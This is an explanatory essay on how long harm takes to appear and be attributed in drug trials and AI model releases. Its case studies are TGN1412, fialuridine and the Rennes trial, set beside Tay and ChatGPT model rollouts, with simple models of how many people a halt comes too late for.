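# How long harm takes to show in drug trials and AI releases, and whether a pause comes in time

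## The stages between exposure and a halt

Drugs and AI systems reach people before anyone knows all the harm they can do, so makers and regulators rely on being able to stop them once something goes wrong. How much a stop helps depends heavily on its timing. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it offline about 16 hours later because users had got it to post racist messages. Fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, looked safe for much longer. In a 1993 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, patients reported only fairly mild side effects for eight weeks, and the first went into hospital with liver failure after 13 weeks, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). The doctors told everyone to stop taking the drug, but six more patients still became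 severely ill.

Exposure is a person's contact with the product, through a dose of a drug or a period of using an AI system. The *onset latency* runs from exposure to the first sign of harm in that person. The *attribution delay* runs from that first sign until somebody judges, firmly enough to act, that the product caused the harm. It can include a doctor's first suspicion, a report, a wait for further cases and a long argument over other explanations. Onset latency and attribution delay together make up the *detection latency*. The *decision delay* runs from the judgement until exposure stops. A *halt* is any stop to exposure, whether a regulator suspends a trial (a clinical hold), a company withdraws a drug from sale, or a developer restores an earlier version of an AI model (a rollback). *Harm after the halt* is harm that appears after exposure has ended, in people who were exposed before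 then.

Onset latency has two parts. In 1981 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman separated the induction period, from the action of a cause to the start of disease, from the latent period, from the start of disease to its detection. In a lung cancer caused by smoking, the induction period is the years in which smoke damages cells until one turns malignant, and the latent period is the years in which the tumour grows unnoticed. Better detection can shorten only the latent period, because a scan may find a small tumour before the patient starts to cough but cannot find one that has not formed yet. Onset latency covers the whole induction period and the part of the latent period before the first sign. The time between the first sign and someone recognising what it means belongs to the attribution delay. In infectious disease modelling, "latent period" instead means the time until an infected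 person becomes infectious, as *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* explains.

Historical records seldom give these intervals separately. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, recorded when each drug was launched, when the reaction that led to its withdrawal was first reported, and when it was first withdrawn in any country. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was four years from launch to report, three from report to withdrawal, and ten from launch to withdrawal. The first two medians don't sum to the third because medians of skewed data need not add up. None of these intervals measures onset latency, because a drug that injures one patient in 50,000 within an hour of the first dose can still go years without a report if few people take it or no doctor makes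 the connection. Drugs whose reactions were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after the report.

### What testing can find before release

Drug developers widen exposure in steps. *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the usual sequence. Phase 1 lasts several months and has 20 to 100 participants, in whom researchers look for a tolerable dose and acute side effects. Phase 2 has up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3, which supplies most of the safety data, has 300 to 3,000 participants and lasts one to four years. Each patient may take the drug for much less time than the study lasts. For medicines intended for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions, ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared by European, Japanese and American regulators, recommends about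 1,500 people in all, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. This recommendation is based on the observation that most adverse reactions first occur in the first few months. As the guideline acknowledges, information on timing is incomplete, and short follow-up cannot detect reactions that first occur later.

Practice varies a good deal around those numbers. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Of the 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use, 83 met the six-month recommendation. The public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for another 57, so some of those may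 also have met it. The downward trend is clearer, with the median for all medicines falling from roughly 1,900 people in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017.

AI developers mostly test the model itself, not its effects on people who have used it for a while. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the work into research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), deployment inside the company and deployment to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two versions of its GPT-6 model, covers attempts to get the models to break their rules, false statements, answers to health questions, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. Such tests can expose a bad reply in seconds, but they cannot show how a thousand acceptable replies affect a person over a year. Some developers do use staged release, in which a small group gets the product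 first and access widens only if no harm appears. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch on 9 July 2026, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #77*, but the US government had asked for that stage to assess the model's capabilities, not its effects on users. The last expansion of access can be very large. OpenAI published the GPT-6 report on 7 October 2026 and began moving paying ChatGPT users to the new model the same day, with free users following from 8 October, according to 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

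### How many people a halt comes too late for

Suppose *r* people a day start using a product, and a share *p* of them will be harmed, each after the same onset latency of *L* days. The first harm appears about *L* days after launch, attribution takes another *A* days, and the decision takes *S* more. By the halt, about *r*(*L* + *A* + *S*) people have started using the product. The *rL* people who started in the last *L* days show no harm yet, but about *prL* of them will.

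If 100 people start using a product each day, the risk of harm is 1 percent, the onset latency is 70 days, attribution takes eight days and the decision takes two, the halt comes on day 80. By then 8,000 people have started, and 80 of them will fall ill. Only the 1,000 who started in the first ten days have passed the 70-day latency, so 10 people are ill at the halt and the other 70 will fall ill afterward.

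Eight days and two days is a quick response by any standard, and a quicker one would have gained little. If the doctors had stopped everything on the day of the first case, 70 people would still have come to harm. A slower release does far more, even though it makes the harm slower to recognise:

| Case | Exposed by the halt | Harmed in the end | Showing harm at the halt | Harm still to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
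| *r* = 100, *L* = 70, *A* = 8, *S* = 2 | 8,000 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| The same, with a halt at the first case | 7,000 | 70 | 0 or 1 | about 70 |
| The same, with harm within hours (*L* near 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| *r* = 10, *L* = 70, *A* = 80, *S* = 2 | 1,520 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The attribution delay in the last row is long because the release is slow. Investigators usually want several cases before they blame a product. When 100 people start each day, one new case appears daily, so eight cases take eight days. When ten people start each day, eight cases take 80 days. Either way, about 800 people have to pass through the full onset latency to produce eight cases. But by then the fast release has many more people than the slow one who started after those 800 and are not yet ill.

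All of this rests on strong assumptions, including that a single exposure is enough to cause harm. If harm needs 70 days of continued use, a halt on day 80 spares everyone who has not yet used the product for 70 days, and the 70 later cases never happen. Many products probably fall between these extremes, and emotional dependence on a chatbot may be closer to the second if it builds up with use.

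Another assumption is that everyone has the same onset latency. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, a 2026 paper on mobile phones and cancer, notes that latencies differ between people even for one type of tumour. Earlier work suggested a log-normal distribution, in which many cases fall below the average and a few take much longer. With that kind of variation, the quickest cases give warning before day 70, but harm continues to appear well beyond 70 days after the halt.

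The calculation also assumes the harm is irreversible. If people recover once they stop, or if treatment works on those not yet ill, 70 is too high. The calculation leaves out the time before the first person who will be harmed starts. On average, 1/*p* people start before one who will be harmed, which in the example is 100 people, or one day. If the harm affects one person in 100,000, it is 100,000 people, which takes nearly three years at 100 a day.

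### What growth does

A successful product seldom gains users at a steady rate. If harm has an onset latency of *L* months and the number of people who have ever used the product doubles every *d* months, only a fraction 1/2^(*L*/*d*) of them have been exposed long enough to show harm. With a latency of 12 months and a doubling every three months, the number doubles four times during the latency, so that fraction is one in 16.

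Suppose 1.6 million people have used such a product and 1 percent of them will come to harm. Only 100,000 started a year or more ago, so 1,000 cases are visible and 15,000 have yet to appear. An analyst who divides the visible cases by the number of users gets a risk of about 0.06 percent, a sixteenth of the true figure. Growth also makes delay more harmful, because a larger share of users start after the first case has appeared. In the steady example, that share was one-eighth. Here it is half if attribution and the decision together take three months.

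ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of an interview with an OpenAI manager. It had 900 million in late February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). So at least a quarter of November's weekly users were not weekly users eight months before, and probably more, since some of February's users will have left. If the number of users kept growing by a fifth every two months for a year, the factor for a 12-month latency would be about 3. That is much lower than 16, but it applies to far more people.

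Individual models stay in service for less time than the product does. OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT 90 days after its public launch, almost exactly the 13 weeks that fialuridine's harm took to appear. If something specific to GPT-5.6 had caused a harm with the same delay, it would have appeared just as the model was leaving service, in people already using its successor, and anyone looking for the cause would have had to consider both models.

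### No cases yet, and cases that would have happened anyway

Tests before release often end without a single case of some feared harm. The more people tested, the smaller the risk that could have gone undetected. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a formula widely known as the rule of three. If none of *n* people is harmed, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* escape harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any larger risk would produce at least one case more than 95 percent of the time.

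For the 100 people ICH wants on a drug for a year, the limit is 3 percent, which is also the figure in its guideline. For 1,500 people, it is 1 in 500. The median orphan medicine in the European count was tested in 333 people, so it could harm nearly 1 in 100 even if its trials harmed nobody. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people, more than almost any drug trial has. At that risk, a product with 1.2 billion users would still harm 120,000 of them.

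The *n* in the formula has to be the number of people observed for longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a drug causes harm after ten months. A company that has treated 1,500 people, but only 100 of them for a full year, can rule out a risk above roughly 3 percent, and the other 1,400 may add almost nothing. If nobody has taken the drug for ten months, a clean record provides no evidence about that harm.

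The rule also assumes that one case would be meaningful evidence, which is true only of harms people almost never suffer otherwise. The *background rate* is how often the same harm occurs in people who were never exposed. If a product injures 1 percent of its users, it will injure about ten of the first 1,000 who have been exposed long enough. If the injury is a liver disease that normally strikes one person in 100,000, ten cases are unmistakable, and a good doctor might be suspicious after two. If it is depression, and 5 percent of these users would have become depressed anyway, investigators see about 60 cases where they expected 50. Chance typically moves a count of 50 up or down by about seven, so 60 cases are weak evidence that the product causes depression.

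More people would settle it, but the number needed rises steeply as the risk gets smaller. If the background rate is 5 percent and the product harms 1 percent of people, it takes about 2,000 people for the extra cases to stand two standard deviations above the background. If the product harms 0.1 percent, it takes about 200,000. A tenfold smaller risk therefore needs a hundredfold larger group, or only a tenfold larger one if the harm almost never occurs without the product.

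Even those figures assume that the investigators know the background rate, which they often have to estimate. A placebo-controlled trial measures it directly, in similar patients over the same months. Many early drug trials have no comparison group, which leaves doctors "in a quandary," as the Institute of Medicine put it, over whether an isolated illness came from the drug or the disease. An AI company that moves all its users to a new model within days loses the same comparison, because no similar users remain on the old model to show how many would have become depressed without the change.

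## TGN1412 in 2006, a drug that harmed within hours

The trial of TGN1412 had a comparison group, but its doctors hardly needed one to see the harm. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped to use against autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and against a cancer of the immune system. On 13 March 2006 the research company Parexel gave it to people for the first time, in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the antibody and two received saline as a placebo. About 16 hours later, all six men given the antibody were in intensive care. They survived, but two of them needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

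### From the first dose to intensive care

Eight men received infusions that began ten minutes apart, the first at 08:00 and the last at 09:10, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), which took the times from the official British inquiry. The second and eighth men received the placebo. The other six received the antibody at 08:00, 08:20, 08:30, 08:40, 08:50 and 09:00, and each infusion took three to six minutes.

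The times below come from *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), a report by the doctors who later took over the men's care. They are measured from each man's own infusion.

| Minutes after infusion: median (range) | Event |
|---|---|
| 59 (58–120) | Violent shivering in four men |
| 60 (50–90) | Severe headache in five men |
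| 77 (57–95) | Pain in the lower back in all six |
| 240 (210–280) | Fall in blood pressure in all six |
| 280 (240–390) | Temperature of 39.5 to 40 °C |
| 331 (315–346) | First dose of a steroid, to calm the immune system |
| 720 | One man enters intensive care |
| About 960 | The other five enter intensive care |

After the steroid the men seemed to improve for a while. Then one man's blood pressure fell to 65/40, his lungs began to fail, and 12 hours after his infusion he was on a ventilator. The doctors feared the others would deteriorate too, so they moved them as well. Over the next four hours all six struggled to breathe, and their kidneys and blood clotting were failing.

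The harm came within hours, rather than building up over weeks as it did with fialuridine, because of how TGN1412 activated immune cells. A T cell, one of the white blood cells that direct an immune response, normally needs two signals before it acts. Its receptor has to recognise a foreign molecule, and another cell has to engage a second protein on its surface, called CD28. TGN1412 activated T cells through CD28 alone. Most T cells carry CD28, and an infusion puts the whole dose into the blood within minutes, so a great many cells could respond at once. Activated immune cells release cytokines, signalling molecules that activate more immune cells, which then release more cytokines. Doctors call this a cytokine storm when it runs out of control. The men's median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre before the infusion to 1,760 an hour later and 4,676 after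 four hours. Suntharalingam and colleagues thought that some cells might have released TNF-α they had already made and stored, which would have saved the time needed to produce it.

### Attribution was quick, and the halt still came too late

The six men given TGN1412 fell ill almost together, about an hour after receiving it. They were aged 19 to 34 and had been well for the previous two weeks, so the background rate of such an illness among them was practically zero. Both men on placebo stayed well. If the drug had done nothing and six of the eight men had fallen ill for some other reason, the chance that those six would be exactly the ones given the drug is 1 in 28, or about 0.036. By the usual standards of a drug trial, that is only moderately strong evidence. The Royal Statistical Society, which made this calculation, thought it fell far short of the certainty that everyone rightly felt.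 The calculation leaves out the timing of the reactions and every doctor's knowledge that saline doesn't cause them.

Ruling out other explanations took about three weeks. Somebody told the police in case of sabotage. The British drug regulator, the MHRA, tested the batch and checked how Parexel had prepared and given the drug. On 5 April it reported that it had found no errors and that the most likely cause was an unpredicted biological action of the drug itself, according to the news report *UK clinical trial disaster*. The MHRA had already suspended the trial on 14 March, the day after the infusions.

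This made no difference to the six men, because the last dose of antibody had gone in by about 09:06 on the first morning. One man may have felt ill before the sixth was dosed, although it is often said that all six had received the drug before anyone had symptoms. No recorded symptom began sooner than 50 minutes after an infusion, so the earliest possible warning was at about 08:50, just as the fifth man's infusion was starting. Attarwala (2010) states in *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's development, that the first man was already ill when the sixth received his dose. The published ranges are consistent with this but don't prove it. If the first man's headache came at the median time, it began at 09:00, the minute the sixth infusion was due. Either way, an exceptionally alert team could have spared one man out of six.

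The suspension did protect people who had not yet started. Parexel had planned to treat four groups of eight, at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram, and to watch each group for at least 14 days before moving to the next. Another 18 volunteers would have received the antibody, the last six at 50 times the dose that put the first six in intensive care. The planned gap between groups was more than 300 times the onset latency, while the gap between individuals was about a sixth of the onset latency.

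### What a longer gap would have changed

The ten-minute interval between doses had no medical rationale. The information sheet told volunteers that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". Neither the MHRA's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval, according to the Royal Statistical Society.

The planners had a fair idea of when a reaction would come if there was one. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reported that the trial protocol mentioned that a cytokine storm could in theory occur within the first few hours after infusion. In monkeys, two cytokines had peaked two hours after the first dose. But the monkeys had shown no illness, even at 500 times the dose planned for the men, and an MHRA spokesman said afterwards that the animal tests had given no evidence of a cytokine burst. The planners therefore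 considered the danger unlikely. That was a defensible reading of the animal results, but a weaker reason for ignoring the timing, because waiting a few hours would have been little trouble.

An immunologist writing on TeGenero's notepaper had assured the ethics committee that staff would monitor cytokine levels closely. The protocol required staff to draw blood one and four hours after each dose and send it to an outside laboratory. The first man's one-hour sample was due at 09:00, so even an instant result would have arrived as the last dose of antibody was being given.

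Suppose that Parexel had kept the same order of drug and placebo but waited longer between men, and that the first man's illness followed the median course. The number who receive the antibody then depends on the gap and on how much evidence the doctors want before they stop:

| Gap between men | Stop at severe headache (1 hour) | Stop at fall in blood pressure (4 hours) | Stop at first need for intensive care (12 hours) | Time to dose all eight if nothing goes wrong |
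|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 | 70 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 | 35 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 days |

A 90-minute gap is longer than the onset latency, and it would have spared five men if the doctors had stopped at the first bad headache. But they might have continued, because headache is common in early drug trials, even among people on placebo, and with only one man treated there would have been no cluster of cases to alarm them. If they had waited until he needed intensive care, the 90-minute gap would have saved nobody. The gap therefore has to be longer than the onset latency, the attribution delay and the decision delay combined. In the formula from the previous section, about *r*(*L* + *A* + *S*) people start before a halt, and a long enough gap makes *r* small enough to reduce that number to one.

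The first man would have fallen ill under every schedule in the table. Only a lower dose, better laboratory tests or a decision not to run the trial could have protected him, though a slower infusion might have helped a little. The infusions in this trial took a few minutes, and a British industry task force later recommended that a first infusion last at least an hour. Staff can then stop partway if a reaction starts before the infusion ends.

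A wait after the first man might have revealed nothing, because Parexel randomly assigned the placebo to one of the first four men and one of the last four, giving the first man a one-in-four chance of receiving saline. The Royal Statistical Society suggested, among other options, treating volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, with a wait after each pair. Treating six people with the drug would then take five waits, or five days if each wait lasted 24 hours. This is a modest delay for a company that already planned to watch each group for at least two weeks. The statisticians could think of no compelling reason to treat volunteers together except speed, cost, convenience and somewhat less variable measurements.

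Choosing how long to wait is harder when nobody has taken the drug before. The industry task force proposed waiting at least until the drug was expected to peak in the blood or have its greatest effect. The statisticians suggested that early in a trial it might be safer to wait until its level in the blood had fallen again. Both rules depend on predictions from animals, and both assume that harm follows the drug's concentration fairly closely. That assumption was reasonable for TGN1412, but it would fail for a drug that does its damage slowly or leaves the blood long before the patient feels ill.

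### The European guideline and the Rennes trial

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to draw lessons from the trial. For novel and potentially higher-risk drugs, the group advised giving the first dose to one person only, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a European Commission news item on CORDIS. This practice is known as staggered dosing, or as sentinel dosing when one or two people are dosed before the rest of a group. The group's final report, in December 2006, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). European regulators included staggered dosing in a non-binding guideline on first-in-human trials in September 2007. By 2016, the recommendations in force amounted to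 treating volunteers one after another unless the company gave reasons not to, according to *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la realisation* (d’Autume and Duhamel, 2016), a French government inquiry into a trial in Rennes.

In that trial the French company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a compound from the Portuguese drugmaker Bial that acts on the body's cannabis-like signalling system. Biotrial used sentinels only in the first group, where one volunteer on the drug and one on placebo took a single dose 24 hours before the other six. Single doses of up to 100 milligrams did no serious harm. In later groups all eight volunteers took a dose together every day, and on 6 January 2016 six people in one such group started on 50 milligrams of the drug. One of them took his fifth dose on the morning of 10 January, showed alarming signs at about 18:30 and reached hospital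 at 21:28. His condition worsened early the next morning, but at 08:00 staff began giving the other seven, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose without first asking the hospital how he was. They stopped dosing that afternoon. The other five on the drug went into hospital between 13 and 15 January, four of them with serious neurological symptoms, and the first man died on 17 January. Biotrial argued that at 08:00 nobody had established what was wrong with him or whether the drug had caused it. But Biotrial had mentioned a possible link in its letter to the hospital the evening before, and d'Autume and Duhamel concluded that this obliged the company to find out more before giving anyone another dose. Dosing stopped less than a day after the man's alarming signs, but the others had received another dose by then. How much harm that dose did is uncertain, since the five had already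 taken five doses each, and one of them later reported symptoms going back to 8 January.

Dosing a sentinel participant 24 hours ahead would have done little to protect this group. The first man's alarming signs came four and a half days after his first dose, so if he had started one day ahead, the others would have taken four doses before he fell ill. To spare them entirely, he would have had to start about five days ahead, and the staff would have had to act on his illness the same evening. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline. It kept staggered dosing and extended its advice to trials that combine single and repeated doses, as the Rennes trial had.

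## Fialuridine in 1993, a drug whose harm appeared after weeks

The first patient to develop liver failure in the fialuridine trial went into hospital 17 days after his last dose. The drug's level in the blood halves every 28 to 30 hours, so less than a ten-thousandth of that dose should still have been in his blood by then. After TGN1412, British experts proposed waits between volunteers that depended on the drug's level in the blood. With fialuridine, those waits would have lasted a few days, but the harm took about three months to appear.

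### From two-week courses to a six-month trial

In the 1970s, chemists at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center made FIAC, a compound that the body rapidly converts into fialuridine, or FIAU. Both are nucleoside analogues, molecules that resemble the building blocks of DNA so closely that a virus uses them when it copies itself, which disrupts the copying. In 1989 and 1990, researchers in San Diego and Seattle gave FIAC to 12 people with HIV, hoping to treat cytomegalovirus, which can damage the retina. According to the Institute of Medicine, they limited treatment to four weeks because the drug's developer, Oclassen Pharmaceuticals, lacked animal studies of longer treatment, and they gave up when the virus did not respond.

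The same team then gave two-week courses of fialuridine itself to 43 people with HIV. It was no better against cytomegalovirus. But 30 of them also had hepatitis B, and in most of those 30 the level of hepatitis B virus in the blood fell steeply and stayed low for up to six weeks after treatment. No earlier drug had done as well. In 1992 Jay Hoofnagle, a liver specialist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave fialuridine for 28 days to 24 people with hepatitis B but not HIV. Side effects were mild, and virus levels fell by 70 to 95 percent at the three higher doses. The virus later came back in most patients, so Hoofnagle planned a six-month course.

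The daily dose in the new trial was 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at most half the highest dose in the 28-day trial. But over 24 weeks the larger dose adds up to 42 milligrams per kilogram, three times the largest total in the 28-day trial. Eleven of the 15 patients had already taken fialuridine in that trial. The NIH doctors knew them well, so enrolment went unusually fast. The first patient took a dose on 24 March 1993, and ten patients had started by 21 April. The other five followed in June.

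### Thirteen weeks to the halt

For eight weeks the patients had little worse than tiredness and mild nausea. From the ninth week the side effects grew worse, with vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach cramps. The doctors reduced the dose for four patients, and three stopped taking the drug. On 22 June the NIH team discussed the problem with Eli Lilly, the company that had taken over development from Oclassen, and decided to carry on for another week. Virus levels had fallen in all ten of the early patients, and in six the virus had become undetectable.

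Three days later a 42-year-old man known as patient 2 went to an emergency room in Virginia with very low blood pressure and a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood. His liver and kidneys were failing. Adrian DiBisceglie, one of the senior NIH doctors, drove about 80 miles to see him that evening. Hoofnagle heard the news at 1:30 in the morning, and later that morning he and a colleague began phoning all the patients to tell them to stop. The Institute of Medicine describes what happened to the seven who became severely ill:

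| Patient | Last dose | Condition around the halt on 26 June | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 June | Liver and kidney failure on 25 June | Liver transplant, died 6 July |
| 1 | 10 June | Jaundiced on 29 June | Died 30 July |
| 6 | 15 June | In hospital since 17 June with vomiting and fatigue | Two transplants, died 31 August |
| 7 | Late June | Jaundiced on 29 June | Transplant, died 5 July |
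| 4 | 26 June | No new complaints on 26 June | Died 16 July |
| 3 | 26 June | Mild liver impairment on 28 June | Transplant on 4 August, survived |
| 10 | 26 June | Nausea and weakness on 28 June | Transplant on 19 July, survived |

Patient 4 looked well when the doctors examined him on the day of the halt, but he died 20 days later. At the examination, his liver was working normally, and his level of one liver enzyme, a common measure of liver damage, was lower than before treatment.

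All five deaths came after the halt. Of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months, seven became severely ill. The other three had mild symptoms at most, but biopsies later showed the same fatty change in their livers. The five who had started in June had taken the drug for less than a month and had no symptoms. The halt probably saved some of these patients. It also protected the much larger number who would have taken fialuridine in the Phase 3 trials that were about to begin.

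It is less clear that an earlier halt would have saved the other seven. Patients 2, 1 and 6 stopped taking the drug 11 to 18 days before everyone else because they felt ill, and all three died. Since they were already ill when they stopped, their deaths don't prove that stopping early was useless. If the doctors had halted the trial on 8 June, the remaining four would have taken the drug for seven to 11 weeks, and nobody knows whether that was already too long.

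### How the drug did its damage

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that burn fuel to supply most of its energy. They have their own DNA, which carries the instructions for 13 of the proteins that do this work. Jolly, Douglas and colleagues (2020) explain in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* how fialuridine interferes with this DNA. A transporter protein called hENT1 carries the drug into the mitochondria. Enzymes attach three phosphate groups to it, and polymerase gamma, the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, then builds it into the new strand in place of thymidine, one of DNA's four building blocks.

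Most drugs of this kind stop the new strand from growing as soon as the enzyme inserts them. Fialuridine has a chemical group that the next building block can attach to, so copying stops only where the enzyme has inserted several fialuridine units in a row. The damage therefore accumulates slowly, and the copying machinery does not detect the first few insertions as faults.

When copying stops, the patient feels nothing at first, because each cell contains hundreds or thousands of mitochondria and the proteins already in them keep working. But proteins wear out, and a cell with less mitochondrial DNA makes fewer replacements. It can compensate until it has lost roughly 60 to 90 percent of its mitochondrial function, and then its energy supply fails. Doctors found excess lactic acid and droplets of fat in the patients, which build up when cells cannot burn fuel properly.

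The drug clears from the blood within days after a patient stops taking it, but stopping does not remove the drug already built into the cells' DNA. The cells still have to replace worn-out proteins, and they lack good copies of the instructions for making them. This is probably why patient 4 could look well on 26 June and then deteriorate without taking another dose. An NIH review panel also raised the possibility that cells recycle the drug, releasing it from old DNA and building it into new DNA.

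Jolly and colleagues reproduced the delay in human liver cells. They used HepaRG cells, which stop dividing once they mature and can survive for another four weeks. They exposed the cells to 10 micromolar fialuridine, four or five times the peak level they estimated for the patients' blood. After one week, the cells had 23.5 percent as much mitochondrial DNA as untreated cells, but even at a slightly higher concentration their oxygen use had not changed significantly. After two weeks, their spare capacity for using oxygen was down by about a third, and they were beginning to run short of energy and die. After four weeks, 5.8 percent of the mitochondrial DNA remained.

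The concentration needed to halve the HepaRG cells' energy supply fell from over 100 micromolar after one week to between 7 and 17 after two, and about 5 after three. A one-week test would have made the drug look many times safer than a three-week test. In HepG2 cells, a common laboratory line that divides rapidly, the researchers could test for only three days and saw no mitochondrial damage. The HepaRG cells only partly reproduced the harm seen in patients. They did not accumulate fat or lactic acid, and their damage appeared after two weeks instead of nine or more.

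### Why animals tolerated it

Before the trial, animals had received far more fialuridine than any patient would. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that mice had received 50 milligrams per kilogram a day for 90 days, dogs 3 milligrams for 90 days and monkeys 25 milligrams for 30 days, all without significant abnormalities in their tissues or blood chemistry. The leading explanation is that the drug enters human mitochondria more easily, through the transporter hENT1, which mice and rats lack in their mitochondrial membranes.

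This may not be the whole explanation. The monkeys took the drug for only 30 days, and most patients also seemed well after 30 days. Woodchucks are rodents too, but a 1992 experiment on woodchucks with hepatitis found hints of fat in their livers, and the Institute of Medicine later considered them a promising species for studying the toxicity. In rats that took 510 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 2,000 times the highest human dose, for ten weeks, lactic acid rose but liver enzymes stayed normal. The drug can evidently harm some rodents, but the liver enzyme test normally used might miss it.

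Xu and colleagues tested the transporter explanation indirectly, by replacing more than 90 percent of the liver cells in mice with human ones. They gave 15 of these mice 400 milligrams of fialuridine per kilogram a day. By the third day all were lethargic and several had jaundice. One died, and the researchers stopped treatment on day four. Blood lactate averaged 15.9 millimoles per litre, against 3.0 in ordinary mice that had tolerated the same dose for two weeks. The liver enzyme ALT was 11 times as high as in the ordinary mice. Fat had collected in the human parts of the livers, while the remaining mouse tissue looked normal. Lactate rose more in mice with more human liver cells.

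Two weeks of treatment at 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, ten times the highest human dose, produced statistically significant increases in lactate and enzymes. The mice kept their weight and had no visible increase in fat. The researchers also tested sofosbuvir, a related hepatitis C drug that does not poison human livers, and it did not harm these mice. Two drugs are a small test of the method, but the results make a strong case that the earlier animal studies missed the harm because they lacked human liver cells. Nobody had developed such mice by 1992, so no company could have bought them then.

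### The warnings and how doctors explained them

The clearest early warning came from the case of patient 4D, a 59-year-old man who finished the 28-day course on 2 September 1992. He felt well at a check-up that month. In October he became tired and nauseous and had stomach pain. In November surgeons removed his gallbladder, against the advice of the NIH doctors, and found no gallstones. Fluid then built up in his abdomen and lactic acid in his blood, and he died on 6 January 1993, four months after his last dose. This account comes from *Oclassen Clinical Trial R91-001-10 (NIH Protocol 91-DK-AI-213)*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's review published by the National Academies Press.

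The doctors had evidence for blaming the operation. A liver sample that the surgeons took in November contained only a little fat, about as much as before treatment, but pathologists found large amounts at the autopsy. The liver had therefore seemed fairly stable for two months after the drug, then changed soon after an anaesthetic. Someone who knew that mitochondria fail gradually and then suddenly might have interpreted the samples differently, but in 1993 no doctor had seen a drug damage several organs in this way so long after the last dose.

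Another man in the 28-day trial developed numbness and tingling at least four months after he stopped taking the drug. He had had similar symptoms five years earlier while drinking heavily, and his doctors could not determine the cause. The Institute of Medicine later judged that fialuridine was almost certainly responsible.

In response to these two cases, the NIH doctors added nerve tests to the six-month trial and told every participant about patient 4D, although the consent form did not mention his death. When patient 2 arrived with a failing liver and lactic acid in his blood, they recognised the combination and stopped the trial within 12 hours. If they had never seen patient 4D, they would probably have needed a second or third case to do so. But it took about eight months from patient 4D's first symptoms in October to attribute his illness to the drug.

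#### The retreated HIV patients

In the two-week trial, four patients with both HIV and hepatitis B took a second course. Three died within six months of it, and the fourth was hospitalized with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Each case had a plausible cause other than fialuridine. One of the patients who died had three hepatitis viruses, and another's liver had been scarred since at least 1988. The third died of pancreatitis while taking didanosine, an HIV drug known to cause it. The surviving patient was also taking didanosine and recovered after stopping it.

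The Institute of Medicine estimated that 10 to 20 percent of such HIV patients would have died each year without fialuridine. At the upper figure, each of the four had about a 10 percent chance of dying within six months. The doctors knew of only two of the deaths before the six-month trial, and two or more deaths among four patients would happen by chance about once in 19 times. The third patient died in May 1992, after follow-up had ended, and the doctors did not hear of it until July 1993. Three or more deaths would be hard to ignore, because they would happen by chance about once in 270 times.

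Both figures overstate the evidence against the drug, because these patients stand out only in hindsight and some already had advanced liver disease. The Institute of Medicine thought none of these patients had the full pattern of fialuridine poisoning. Still, most patients in the six-month trial were also taking the drug for a second time, so this small group deserved more weight than its size suggests.

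#### Raised liver enzymes

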